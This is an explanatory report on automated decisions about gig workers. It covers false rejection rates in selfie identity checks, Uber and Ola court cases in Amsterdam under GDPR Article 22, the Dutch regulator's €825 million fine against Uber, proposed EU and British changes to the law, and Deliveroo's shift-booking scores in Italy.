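A false rejection rate that sounds negligible for a single check can affect most workers over a year. Suppose a courier takes one check on each of 250 working days, and each check has an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly rejecting her. Her chance of passing all of them is 0.995²⁵⁰, or about 29%, so she has about a 71% chance of at least one wrongful rejection. At a false rejection rate of 0.1% that chance is 22%, and at 1% it is 92%.

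This calculation assumes that everyone runs the same risk, which is unlikely. A courier with a dark reference photo, a scratched lens or a face that the software handles badly will fail again and again for the same reason. Suppose instead that 90% of couriers have a false rejection rate of 0.1% and the other 10% have a rate of 4.1%. The average is still 0.5%, but the consequences are very different:

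| Illustration, 250 checks each | At least one wrongful failure | At least two | Average number per courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0.5% | 71% | 36% | 1.25 |
| The 90% of couriers at 0.1% | 22% | 3% | 0.25 |
| The 10% of couriers at 4.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 10.25 |
| Both groups together | 30% | 12% | 1.25 |

When wrongful failures cluster among the same couriers, the share of couriers who ever fail drops from 71% to 30%. But a tenth of the workforce then has 82% of the wrongful failures, and almost everyone in that tenth fails at least twice. A platform that reports only its average failure rate doesn't show whether its failures are clustered.

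Clustering also weakens the reasoning behind a two-failure rule like Uber's. A second failure would be fairly strong evidence that somebody else was using the account if failures were independent, but a rightful holder with a bad reference photo is likely to fail again. Another selfie taken the same evening under the same street lamp will probably have the same fault as the first.

Even when a system rejects only a small share of innocent people, they can make up a large share of everyone it rejects. As a second illustration, suppose impostors make 1% of 100,000 checks, the software catches 95% of the impostors, and the false rejection rate is again 0.5%. The software would reject 950 checks by impostors and 495 by innocent people, so about 34% of its rejections would be wrong.

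| | Rightful holder | Impostor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 98,505 | 50 | 98,555 |
| Rejected | 495 | 950 | 1,445 |
| Total | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The software correctly accepts 99.5% of rightful account holders, yet 495 of its 1,445 rejections, about a third, are of the rightful worker. This happens because honest couriers outnumber impostors by 99 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes. If the platform drives impostors away until they make only 0.1% of the checks, the software catches 95 of them and wrongly rejects about 500 honest couriers. Mistakes then make up 84% of rejections, even though the software is as accurate as before. Treating each rejection as proof of account sharing therefore becomes less fair as account sharing becomes rarer.

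### What surveys of Indian workers found

Most of the field evidence on selfie checks comes from India, but none of it gives an error rate. In 2022 MIT Technology Review surveyed 150 Uber drivers there, and almost half said problems with their selfies had locked them out, temporarily or permanently. Many blamed a haircut, a shaved head or a new beard, and about a quarter blamed poor light. Adnan Taqi, a driver in Mumbai, was locked out for 48 hours after taking a selfie around dusk, and later for a week after taking one when he hadn't shaved for a few days. Santosh Kumar, a driver in Hyderabad, said he pulled over under a street light whenever Uber asked for a selfie after dark.

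Uber replied after publication that it never deactivates anyone based on face recognition alone. It said that at least two people review each mismatch the software flags, that the review takes less than 25 seconds, and that the tool can handle changes in hair. The magazine added the reply to its article and removed the opening anecdote about one driver. Whether such quick reviews catch the software's errors is a separate question.

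The survey's sample was not representative. The reporter first looked for locked-out drivers through unions, according to Pulitzer Center's *How I Investigated the Impact of Facial Recognition on Uber Drivers* (2023). She then gathered about 250 responses through union leaders, journalism students and her own phone calls, and discarded 100, mostly from drivers for Uber's rival Ola. Drivers with a grievance had more reason to answer. The survey also relied on drivers' own explanations for their lockouts.

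Even taken at face value, the survey result is compatible with software that is right more than 99% of the time. With one check a day for 250 days, a false rejection rate of 0.28% would wrongly reject half of all drivers at least once, and Uber had been running the checks in India since 2017, sometimes several times a day. The survey is therefore better evidence of how many drivers such errors may reach, and of how a lockout harms them, than of how accurate the software is.

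Newer studies are less specific, though some are larger. *Prisoners on Wheels?* (PAIGAM, 2024) reports a labour organisation's survey of 5,302 cab drivers and 5,082 delivery workers in eight cities between April 2022 and April 2023. About 83% of the drivers and 87% of the delivery workers said account blocking affected them. But the survey asked how much "the issue" affected them, so workers who only feared a block could answer "extremely". The answers also do not separate blocks over face checks from blocks over ratings or complaints. The survey teams chose respondents deliberately and through personal contacts, with help from a federation of drivers' unions.

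School students working with a union interviewed 60 workers in Hyderabad (NewsMeter, *Half of gig workers in Hyderabad face sudden ID blocking*, 2025). Of these, 45% had had an account blocked or suspended, again for any reason, and 48% of those who answered a question about explanations said they had received none. The students found interviewees by booking services through the apps, so they could not reach workers whom a platform had permanently shut out, and the results may understate the most serious cases. Kumar and Narayanan, whose interviewees described selfie checks, give no failure rate.

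### The figures platforms keep to themselves

To work out how often rightful workers fail, an outsider would need the number of checks, the share of people who fail at the first attempt, the threshold, and the number of failures that turned out to be wrong. They would need separate figures for face detection, liveness and matching, broken down by skin tone, sex, age and type of phone. They would also need to know how many failures involve the same people. No platform publishes all these figures. Uber told MIT Technology Review that it regularly tests, partly with Microsoft, how well its check works for different skin complexions, but it gave no results, and Microsoft declined to comment. Uber also did not answer questions about its accuracy rate and training data from Entrackr, an Indian news site.

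A platform may not know its own false rejection rate, because its records show which checks failed but not who took the selfies. Counting successful appeals would miss wrongly rejected workers who gave up or never found out how to appeal. To measure the rate, the platform would have to take a random sample of failed checks and establish who took each selfie, through a call or new identity evidence.

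## Uber and Ola drivers in the Amsterdam courts

Manjang relied mainly on discrimination law. Other drivers, whom Uber had accused of fraud, used data protection law to find out what Uber alleged they had done. They lost most of their case in 2021 but won most of it on appeal in 2023, when the court examined whether the people who reviewed Uber's fraud alerts had any real influence on the outcome.

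### Why British drivers sued in the Netherlands

The ADCU, the union that helped fund Manjang's case, said it had seen more than a thousand drivers lose their accounts over alleged fraud since 2018, with no chance to appeal, according to HRreview's *Uber taken to court after firing drivers using automated algorithms*. Uber replied that a specialist team had manually reviewed the cases of the drivers who were suing.

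In February 2021 the UK Supreme Court recognised Uber drivers as workers, but that status did not protect them from unfair dismissal (Social Europe's *UK gig drivers recognised as workers*). UK drivers for Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, sued in Amsterdam because both companies controlled their drivers' data from the Netherlands (ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory*).

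Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data from platforms, supported the cases. Its director, James Farrar, was also the union's general secretary and had helped bring the Supreme Court case. The organisation wanted to pool drivers' data in a trust so drivers could bargain with the platforms on more equal terms.

Four drivers, three from Britain and one from Lisbon, challenged their deactivation by Uber. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), Uber accused one driver of irregular trips and another of using software to manipulate its app, but did not explain further. In two parallel cases, other drivers asked Uber and Ola for their data and for an explanation of the systems that managed them.

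Uber argued that drivers from Britain and Portugal could not sue in Amsterdam and that their collective data requests abused the law. The district court rejected both arguments, according to TaxiPoint's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory*.

### The district court accepts Uber's account

The Amsterdam District Court ruled on all three cases in March 2021. Uber said its software only issued alerts. A specialised team then investigated, and Uber deactivated an account only if two team members agreed (De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*). The court held that people had therefore made the decisions, so the drivers had no right to an explanation of the software's logic.

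The court had not tested Uber's description because the drivers had not contested it, and Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021, *The Ola & Uber judgments*). According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, the court still ordered Uber to show two of the four drivers the personal data behind the fraud accusation, because Uber had never told them what the alleged fraud consisted of.

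Ola lost on one important point, its automatic deductions from drivers' earnings for trips that its system classified as invalid. The court held that these were solely automated decisions with a significant effect, because they changed what drivers were entitled to under their agreement with Ola. Ola had to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decisions, so that drivers could check whether a deduction was correct and lawful. As far as Gellert and colleagues knew, no court in Europe had recognised such a right to an explanation before.

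Drivers failed to show that several other systems, including Uber's matching of drivers with passengers, affected them significantly. But Ola had to give drivers access to the information behind their earning profiles and fraud probability scores, according to Eurofound's *District Court of Amsterdam*.

### A judgment in Uber's absence

On 14 April 2021 the press reported a seemingly opposite result, in which the same court had ordered Uber to reinstate six other drivers, five British and one Dutch, whom the company had accused of fraud such as account sharing (UNLEASH's *HR tech gone wrong* (2021)). The court had given this judgment on 24 February, before the March rulings, according to a Leiden law professor's slides on Zwenneblog (2022).

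The court ruled that the deactivations were solely automated, annulled them and gave Uber a week to reverse them. ITPro's *Uber ordered to reinstate drivers fired by its algorithm* reported a penalty of €5,000 a day, capped at €150,000.

Uber had not defended the case and said it had known nothing about it. The company called the judgment "automatic and not considered" and promised to contest it. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, replied that bailiffs had served both the summons and the judgment at Uber's Amsterdam headquarters, according to ITV's *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021).

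The court heard only one side, so its judgment is weak evidence of how Uber made these decisions. It is more useful as an example of a remedy. Although the GDPR does not expressly give workers a right to get their accounts back, the court used Article 22 to order Uber to restore them.

### When a human review is only symbolic

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the appeals in all three March cases. Its standard for human involvement matches guidelines by Europe's data protection authorities, which *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises. Under this standard, a person's part in the decision must be more than symbolic, and that person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

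Uber again relied on its two-stage procedure. Software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and two members of the risk team made the final decision. Internal protocols told them to consider other facts besides the software's output, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. On paper this looks like a meaningful human review, but the court wanted evidence that it had happened and found little:

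- Nothing showed that Uber had contacted three of the four drivers or let them give their side, and its messages to them did not specify what they had done.
- The risk team worked remotely in Kraków, and Uber did not make clear what qualifications or knowledge its members had (TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*).
- Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a temporarily blocked driver and then decided on the basis of that conversation (WageIndicator's *April 2023*).

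The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The three deactivations were therefore solely automated and infringed Article 22.

The fourth driver lost. Uber had told him what behaviour led to his deactivation, and nobody disputed that it had interviewed him first. The court found that this made real human involvement plausible enough.

The union later said the court had found the review to be merely symbolic. That slightly overstates the ruling. The court found only that Uber, which had the records, had failed to prove that the reviewers did more than approve whatever the software proposed. Uber still maintained that people had made the decisions, and stressed that the rulings concerned a few drivers it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

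The court's treatment of the interview is open to question. An interview lets a driver explain an odd trip, for example by mentioning a closed road or a faulty phone, but it doesn't prove that the interviewer could act on the explanation. Manjang exchanged messages with several people at Uber, and none of them could see the records they needed. A court would learn more about whether reviewers have real influence from how often they disagree with the software and what they look at when they do.

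### Trips and pay as automated decisions

The other two appeals extended the right to an explanation well beyond deactivation. The differences from the first round were large:

| System | District court, 2021 | Court of appeal, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's fraud deactivations | Made by people | Solely automated for three drivers, but not for the fourth |
| Uber's matching of drivers and passengers | No significant effect shown | Automated decision that Uber must explain |
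| Ola's allocation of trips | No significant effect shown | Automated decision that Ola must explain |
| Ola's earning profiles | No significant effect shown | Ola must explain their use in automated decisions |

Ekker's summary of the automated decisions also includes the calculation of prices, driver ratings and fraud probability scores. Some of these scores had no visible consequence, such as a lockout, but could still influence which work a driver received and what it paid.

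The court's reasoning about pay is particularly useful to workers. Under upfront pricing, Uber sets the price before the trip begins. Because the system prices every trip, the court considered the combined effect of these decisions on a driver's income. A single poor price costs a driver perhaps a few euros, which hardly looks like a "significant effect" on its own. Considering the combined effect could also help Danuta, the invented courier, if her platform sends her fewer orders without telling her.

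### Reasons without the recipe for fraud

Uber and Ola also argued that their systems were trade secrets, and that if they disclosed how they detected fraud, competitors could copy the methods and fraudsters could evade them.

The court did not accept this as a reason to disclose nothing. According to BDK Advokati, the court pointed out in the deactivation case that the GDPR's express exception for the rights of others limits the right to a copy of personal data, not the right to information about automated decisions. Dutch law does let a company refuse an access request when refusal is necessary and proportionate to protect others. But Metikoš explains that refusing everything was neither, because the companies could have disclosed part of the information and still protected their secrets.

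The court required the platforms to name the factors behind a decision and the weight of each "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. For Danuta's fraud flag, the platform might say that location mismatches make up about 60% of the score, cancelled orders 30% and delivery times 10% (invented figures). She would know that her phone's location mattered most, but she would still need the location log to find out which delivery had counted against her.

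Platforms can reasonably keep exact thresholds secret, because a fraudster who learns that the software flags an account after five suspicious trips in a week can stop at four. The court's reference to aggregate weights seems to leave room for this. But preventing fraud is a poor reason to hide the facts of a case, because a driver who invented a trip already knows which one it was, and an innocent driver cannot answer the accusation until Uber identifies the trip.

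Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised Ekker, reports that the judges also weighed the companies' interest in secrecy against the harm of unexplained dismissals and penalties. A general warning about fraudsters was not enough to justify secrecy when a driver had lost their livelihood.

### €584,000 for staying silent

The drivers then had to return to court to make Uber comply. On 5 October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not given two of them, from Britain and Portugal, the information the appeal court had ordered. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, Uber had described only its human review and disclosed nothing meaningful about the profiling, the factors or the logic. Uber argued that the decisions had not been automated, although the appeal court had already rejected that argument.

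By then Uber owed the drivers €584,000 in penalties, equivalent to €4,000 a day for 146 days. The judge refused to suspend or cap them. She thought Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing its business model. But Uber had sufficiently explained the dismissal of a third driver, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023).

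The penalties were meant to force disclosure, not to replace the drivers' lost earnings. Three years after they first sued, the two drivers had established that Uber owed them an explanation but still did not have it. There seems to be no published appeal ruling on the penalties, and it is unclear how much Uber eventually paid or whether the drivers ever received a full explanation.

### Proving automation without the evidence

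The appeal court interpreted the right to an explanation as covering only decisions that are solely automated and have a legal or similarly significant effect. A driver who wants to know how Uber reached a decision must therefore first show that software made it alone, but the best evidence of that is in the records he is asking to see. The union and Worker Info Exchange objected to this burden after the March 2021 rulings, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*.

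The appeal court lightened the drivers' burden of proof. The drivers could not describe Uber's review in Kraków, but they could show that they had received a vague message, had no conversation with Uber and were told the decision was final. The court then expected Uber to support its account of the review with details that only Uber had. A slide on Zwenneblog (2023) raises the question of whether the deactivation judgment partly reversed the burden of proof. At the very least, a platform that only asserts that its staff reviewed a case now risks losing on that point.

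Metikoš argues that people should get an explanation even when a person makes the final decision, since an algorithm may still have played a crucial part. He finds the court's narrower reading of the GDPR understandable but not compelling, because the English and French texts the court relied on also allow a broader one. In 2020 the Austrian data protection authority granted a request for an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated.

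The broader reading would also stop platforms from avoiding the duty to explain their software by adding a brief but genuine human review. Under the narrow reading, they can do this however strongly the software's score influences the reviewer, and the driver may then know less about the score than if nobody had reviewed his case. He keeps his right to a copy of his data, as the two drivers in March 2021 did, but the data may not show how the software used it.

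### From explanations to damages

In 2026 the dispute shifted from information to fines and pay. In August the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated deactivations, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. In September the press reported that WIE International, a foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange, had filed a new collective action at the Amsterdam District Court over pay and the allocation of trips.

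The foundation wants to represent everyone who has completed at least one Uber trip since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the United Kingdom. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, makes three allegations:

- Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates trips by solely automated decisions, in breach of Article 22.
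- It trains its algorithms on drivers' personal data without a valid legal basis and without properly informing them.
- Between August 2021 and November 2023 it sent their data to the United States without the required safeguards.

The foundation wants Uber to stop the first two practices, destroy the data it used for them, and compensate drivers for lost income and for the stress of constant surveillance. It also seeks the profits Uber made from the drivers' data.

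The foundation commissioned the economic consultancy Oxera to estimate the losses from trip records that drivers had obtained through data requests. In the Dutch data, 48% of drivers ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British data, the share was 66.7% and the average loss was £5,337.

These preliminary figures come from one side of the case. The averages appear to cover only drivers who lost income, so they do not measure the effect on all drivers. More than half of the drivers in the Dutch data did not lose income. Drivers whose pay had fallen may also have been more likely to request their data. The court will have to separate the effect of the algorithm from other changes since 2020, such as fuel prices, passenger demand and the number of drivers.

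In 2023 the appeal court held that Uber's pricing system affects drivers considerably, which helps the foundation. But that case was about explaining the system, and the foundation now wants to stop it. Uber could argue that automation is necessary to perform its contracts with drivers, an exception that the foundation says does not apply. The argument is stronger for pay than for deactivation, since nobody could price each trip by hand while a passenger waits. But even if Uber needs to set prices automatically, it does not follow that it needs to use a driver's personal data to do so.

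*Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) and *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* (Booth, 2026) reported the claim in early September. The court does not appear to have ruled on any part of the claim yet. Under Dutch procedure, the court must first decide whether the foundation may represent the drivers.

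## The Dutch fine of 825 million euros against Uber

In the Amsterdam cases, drivers had to dispute Uber's account of its human reviews while Uber held the records. A regulator can demand such records. On 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software block drivers with no human involvement. It announced the fine on 21 August.

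### Detours, abandoned trips and low ratings

The case concerns incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. Uber's systems suspended drivers' accounts when they detected possible fraud or when customer ratings fell too low, and deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. The Dutch regulator held that these decisions were solely automated and breached Article 22 of the GDPR.

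Sterling, who saw the decision for Reuters, reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the suspected frauds included taking unnecessary detours to inflate the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. A detour or cancellation can have an innocent explanation, such as a closed road or a passenger who is not at the pick-up point. The software has the route and the cancellation, but often only the driver can explain them.

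The regulator also found that Uber had breached Article 13 by telling drivers too little about its automated decisions. Drivers therefore could not properly understand or challenge what had happened to them, according to Newman (2026) in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations*.

### Six years from complaint to fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers, and added to the complaint in 2021. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases. Uber's is in the Netherlands, so the CNIL forwarded the file to the Dutch authority. The Dutch authority opened its investigation in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

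CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists three fines that resulted from the complaint. The Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data outside the EU. The third fine, over automated suspensions, came about six years after the complaint and eight years after the earliest incidents. Uber is contesting all three, and Newman reports that the appeals over the latest could take several more years.

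Even so, 171 drivers obtained an investigation that none of them could have carried out alone, and they did not have to pay for a lawsuit against Uber. But a driver who needs his account back this week gets little help from a procedure that takes six years.

### Why a temporary suspension counts

Permanent deactivation clearly has the significant effect that Article 22 requires. The regulator held that temporary suspension does too because, as the CNIL explains, a driver with a blocked account can no longer earn money by giving rides. On this reasoning, the effect begins when the income stops, even if the platform later finds that the driver did nothing wrong.

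Uber replied that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never made them permanent without human review. But a driver who takes in €150 a day and pays €50 a day to lease his car (invented figures) would lose €450 in fares during a three-day suspension and still owe €150 for the car. A reviewer could reopen his account on the third day, but he would not recover the lost working time. Danuta, the invented courier, lost two days' work this way because of a fraud score that nobody explained to her.

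Some interruptions are surely too short to count, such as a five-minute wait before a driver can retake a selfie, which hardly affects his livelihood. The published summaries do not set a minimum length. Uber has not said how long its suspensions lasted or how often they hit the same drivers, and "usually brief" does not specify how long the exceptions were.

The point matters for other platforms too, because many suspend workers first and investigate later. If the suspension is itself a significant decision, human review before permanent deactivation comes too late to make the suspension lawful. The platform then needs either a person to approve the suspension or one of the exceptions in Article 22.

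A duty manager could approve a suspension within minutes when an assault is reported. The platform could let a driver keep working while it checks a suspicious detour, since it could lose at most part of one fare. It could also withhold the disputed amount, but it would have to be careful about automating that, because the Amsterdam district court held in 2021 that Ola's automatic deductions from drivers' earnings were significant decisions too.

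### What Uber disputes

The regulator and Uber disagree about whether software permanently closed the accounts of drivers with low ratings. The regulator found that it sometimes did, but Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivation. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reported that Uber said it "no longer" did this, which would imply that it once had. This may be the reporter's loose paraphrase rather than an admission. To settle the question, a court would need records showing whether a person opened each file and what that person did.

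The regulator and Uber disagree less about suspensions for suspected fraud than their statements suggest. The regulator's finding is about temporary suspensions, while Uber's reported denial is about permanent ones. Uber may well have had a person review every permanent deactivation for fraud and still have broken the law with the earlier temporary suspensions.

Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers across Europe in 2021 because of low ratings. An earlier notice, *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*, reported about 120,000 Uber drivers in Europe at the time of the breaches behind that fine. If the number was similar in 2021, about one driver in 950 lost an account over ratings that year.

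But the figure covers only one year of the period and leaves out every temporary suspension, whether for ratings or suspected fraud. The regulator has not published a total for these suspensions, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. The duty to inform drivers about automated decisions also covers drivers whom the software never suspended.

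The 126 deactivations work out at about one every three days for the whole of Europe. One employee could have read every file and telephoned every driver, so the volume of cases gave Uber no reason to leave these decisions to software. Suspensions for suspected fraud may have been far more numerous, so volume could be a stronger reason for automating those.

Uber said the regulator had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). The company says drivers now get human reviews and can appeal, and the regulator agrees that the violations have stopped. These changes help current drivers but are no defence to a charge covering 2018 to 2022.

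### The contract exception and the size of the fine

Uber could invoke the contract exception by arguing that it cannot run a taxi service without quickly blocking drivers who cheat passengers. The regulator found a breach, so it must have concluded that no exception covered Uber's conduct, but its reasoning is not public. Neither side had published the full decision when The Next Web reported on it in August, and the official summaries do not discuss the exceptions.

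The regulator calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025, which was about €44.5 billion according to PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing industry. The GDPR caps fines for such breaches at 4% of worldwide annual turnover, which for Uber is about €1.78 billion. The fine is 1.85% of turnover, or 46% of the maximum. Only one GDPR fine has been larger, the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

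Because the maximum fine depends on recent turnover, Uber's growth since 2022 raised it, even though the breaches had ended by then. The usual justification is that a fine based on the company's earlier, smaller turnover might not deter it now. Uber can still argue on appeal that the amount is disproportionate to the harm. The summaries do not divide the fine between the automated decisions and the failure to inform, so it is unclear how much would remain if Uber got one of the two findings overturned.

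The fine may be reduced or annulled. According to an analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by May 2026 had been annulled by courts or was still being contested. Uber had appealed by October, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

### What the drivers receive

Administrative fines go to the state, so drivers receive none of the money and have to claim compensation for lost earnings separately. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers seek their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action to claim this compensation. That case is about suspensions and deactivations, whereas the collective action WIE International filed in September is about pay and trip allocation.

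If the decision is upheld on appeal, drivers will find it much easier to show that Uber broke the law, but each will still have to prove a loss. A driver whom Uber suspended for four days in 2019 would need to show that the suspension was automated and what he would probably have earned on those days. Uber holds the best evidence of both, so his right to a copy of his data would matter again.

### Dutch guidance on human intervention

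The regulator found that there had been no human review, so the fine did not test how good a review has to be. In March 2025, the regulator had opened a consultation on what makes human intervention in algorithmic decisions meaningful. Its draft guidance requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when the case calls for it, according to PPC Land.

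The second requirement is harder to meet. A platform can easily write in a job description that reviewers may overrule the software, but if they approve every suspension it proposes, nobody can tell whether they really have that power. To show that they do, the platform would need examples of reversals and the reasons for them. Uber failed to give the Amsterdam appeal court this kind of evidence in 2023.

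A ruling by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, may make a merely formal review even riskier. In SCHUFA, decided in December 2023, the court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that receives it "draws strongly" on it (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Drivers could argue by analogy that a fraud score is the real decision if reviewers nearly always follow it. But in SCHUFA one company produced the score and another used it, so a court might not extend the ruling to a platform that does both.

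In April 2026 the Dutch regulator consulted on a second draft, a 31-page document on the right to an explanation that covers how far trade secrets can limit disclosure. The Court of Justice had already narrowed the trade-secret defence in February 2025. According to Rijo, a company that pleads a trade secret must give the information to the competent regulator or court and cannot simply refuse to answer. The regulator or court, rather than the platform, would then decide whether answering a driver's question really threatens fraud detection.

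The regulator also published a survey that month, in which nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know of their right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them. The survey covered residents in general, so it does not show how many drivers know of the right. It still supports the regulators' practice of treating Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anybody invokes it, because people who had never heard of the right would have no protection if they first had to object.

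### How the Digital Omnibus would change Article 22

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would widen the contract exception. It would also replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. The exceptions for contract, law and consent would become those conditions.

The disagreement over the contract exception is about whether the automation must be necessary for the contract, or only the decision itself. Under the stricter reading of today's law, Uber must show that its contract with drivers requires software to decide alone. This is very hard to show, because one employee could have handled 126 deactivations a year. Under the proposal, Uber could argue that the contract requires it to remove drivers whom passengers rate badly, and that it may choose how to make those decisions. The fact that a human could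 have made them would no longer be enough to defeat Uber's argument.

Supporters say the change clarifies the law. A person could make almost any decision, given enough time and staff, so a strict reading leaves very little of the contract exception. A strict reading may also encourage companies to hire people to approve whatever the software proposes, which costs money without protecting anyone. Turki reports that the Commission estimates the whole package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, though that figure does not show how much the Article 22 change would save. The responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, says simplification "does not mean deregulation", according to Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*.

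The Austrian Chamber of Labour's Brussels office, AK Europa (2026), objects that the Commission is abandoning a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, warns that the changes to necessity and the contract exception would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

According to the trade union institute's study that Turki describes, the proposed wording would have strengthened Uber's position in the Amsterdam deactivation case, because Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers. Uber would still have had to persuade a court that the decisions were necessary, and to give drivers the contract exception's safeguards, including human intervention on request.

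The critics have the better case on deactivation. Supporters are right that a formal approval by an employee protects nobody, but that is a reason to improve the reviews. Their point about cost is reasonable for millions of small decisions, such as pricing trips, but much less so for decisions to end somebody's work.

Member states may already have rejected this part of the proposal. An early Council draft appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was retreating from simplification. It is less clear how Article 22 fared in the position that member states agreed in October, two weeks after a first attempt failed. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*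 describes that position on personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention the article. It does mention new safeguards that would let companies use sensitive data for biometric verification, which could affect selfie checks.

Negotiations between the Council and the European Parliament cannot start until Parliament has a position of its own, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and electronic privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026), and in early December 2026 the proposal was still not law. (The separate part of the package on AI rules moved faster, with a provisional agreement in May.)

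### Britain's new law

Britain has already made a larger change. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Companies may now make significant decisions by software alone if they tell people about those decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies a person, so a lockout based on a face match is harder to automate legally than one based on ratings or a fraud score.

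The British approach does not require companies to argue about necessity and focuses on whether people can challenge a decision. This is a weakness for people who live on daily earnings, because the platform may offer human review after it has stopped their income. Monique Verdier, the Dutch regulator's deputy chair, took the opposite view of Uber's decisions: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

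Applied to what the Dutch regulator found, the three sets of rules would probably give these results:

| Uber's conduct | EU law today | The Commission's proposal | British law since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software suspends drivers for suspected fraud | Unlawful, according to the regulator | Possibly lawful, if necessary for the contract and with safeguards | Lawful with safeguards |
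| Software suspends or deactivates drivers for low ratings | Unlawful, according to the regulator | Possibly lawful, but necessity is harder to show | Lawful with safeguards |
| Drivers receive too little information | Unlawful, according to the regulator | Probably still unlawful | Unlawful |

It is harder to show that an automated decision is necessary for low ratings than for fraud, because ratings fall slowly. If a driver's average has declined over a hundred trips, the platform can wait another day for someone to review it, whereas ongoing fraud may cost passengers money every hour.

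In Britain, Uber's practice as the Dutch regulator described it would probably have broken the law simply because drivers were not properly informed. Uber could have fixed that by sending each driver a clear notice and a link to request a review, while keeping the automatic suspensions. How much the link helped a driver would depend on how quickly somebody answered the request, and the new articles set no fixed deadline for answering.

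## Deliveroo and Glovo in Italy: scores that decide who gets shifts

A worker can lose most of her income even if her account stays open. In Italy, Deliveroo and Glovo scored each rider and let those with low scores book shifts only after others had taken the best ones. Trade unions challenged Deliveroo's scoring in court, and the national data protection authority investigated Glovo's.

### Three booking times on a Monday

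Deliveroo's riders booked sessions for the following week every Monday. The Tribunale di Bologna, the court that heard the unions' case, described the system in its ruling of 31 December 2020. Riders could start booking at one of three times, depending on their scores:

| Booking opened | Who could book | Hours a rider could get |
|---|---|---|
| 11 am | The 15% with the best scores | Up to 40 |
| 3 pm | The next 25% | 13 to 17 |
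| 5 pm | Everyone else | One or two |

The hours are one rider's estimate, not an average for all riders. The rider, Antonio Prisco, had been in all three groups and testified for the unions. But Deliveroo's own witness agreed that booking early gave riders more choice.

A rider's group depended on two measures, reliability and participation. Reliability fell if a rider booked a session but did not log in within the first 15 minutes, and riders could log in only from inside the delivery zone. Participation depended on how often riders made themselves available at the busiest times, from 8 to 10 pm on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays.

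Deliveroo said that cancelling a session less than 24 hours ahead had no effect on a rider's scores. But it warned riders on its website that a day cancelled late still counted among the 14 working days used to calculate their scores. Prisco testified that cancelling late had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him from the second group to the third. Deliveroo's witness denied any effect on reliability but conceded that late cancellation could lower participation. The judge, Chiara Zompì, found that it could lower a rider's standing at least through participation.

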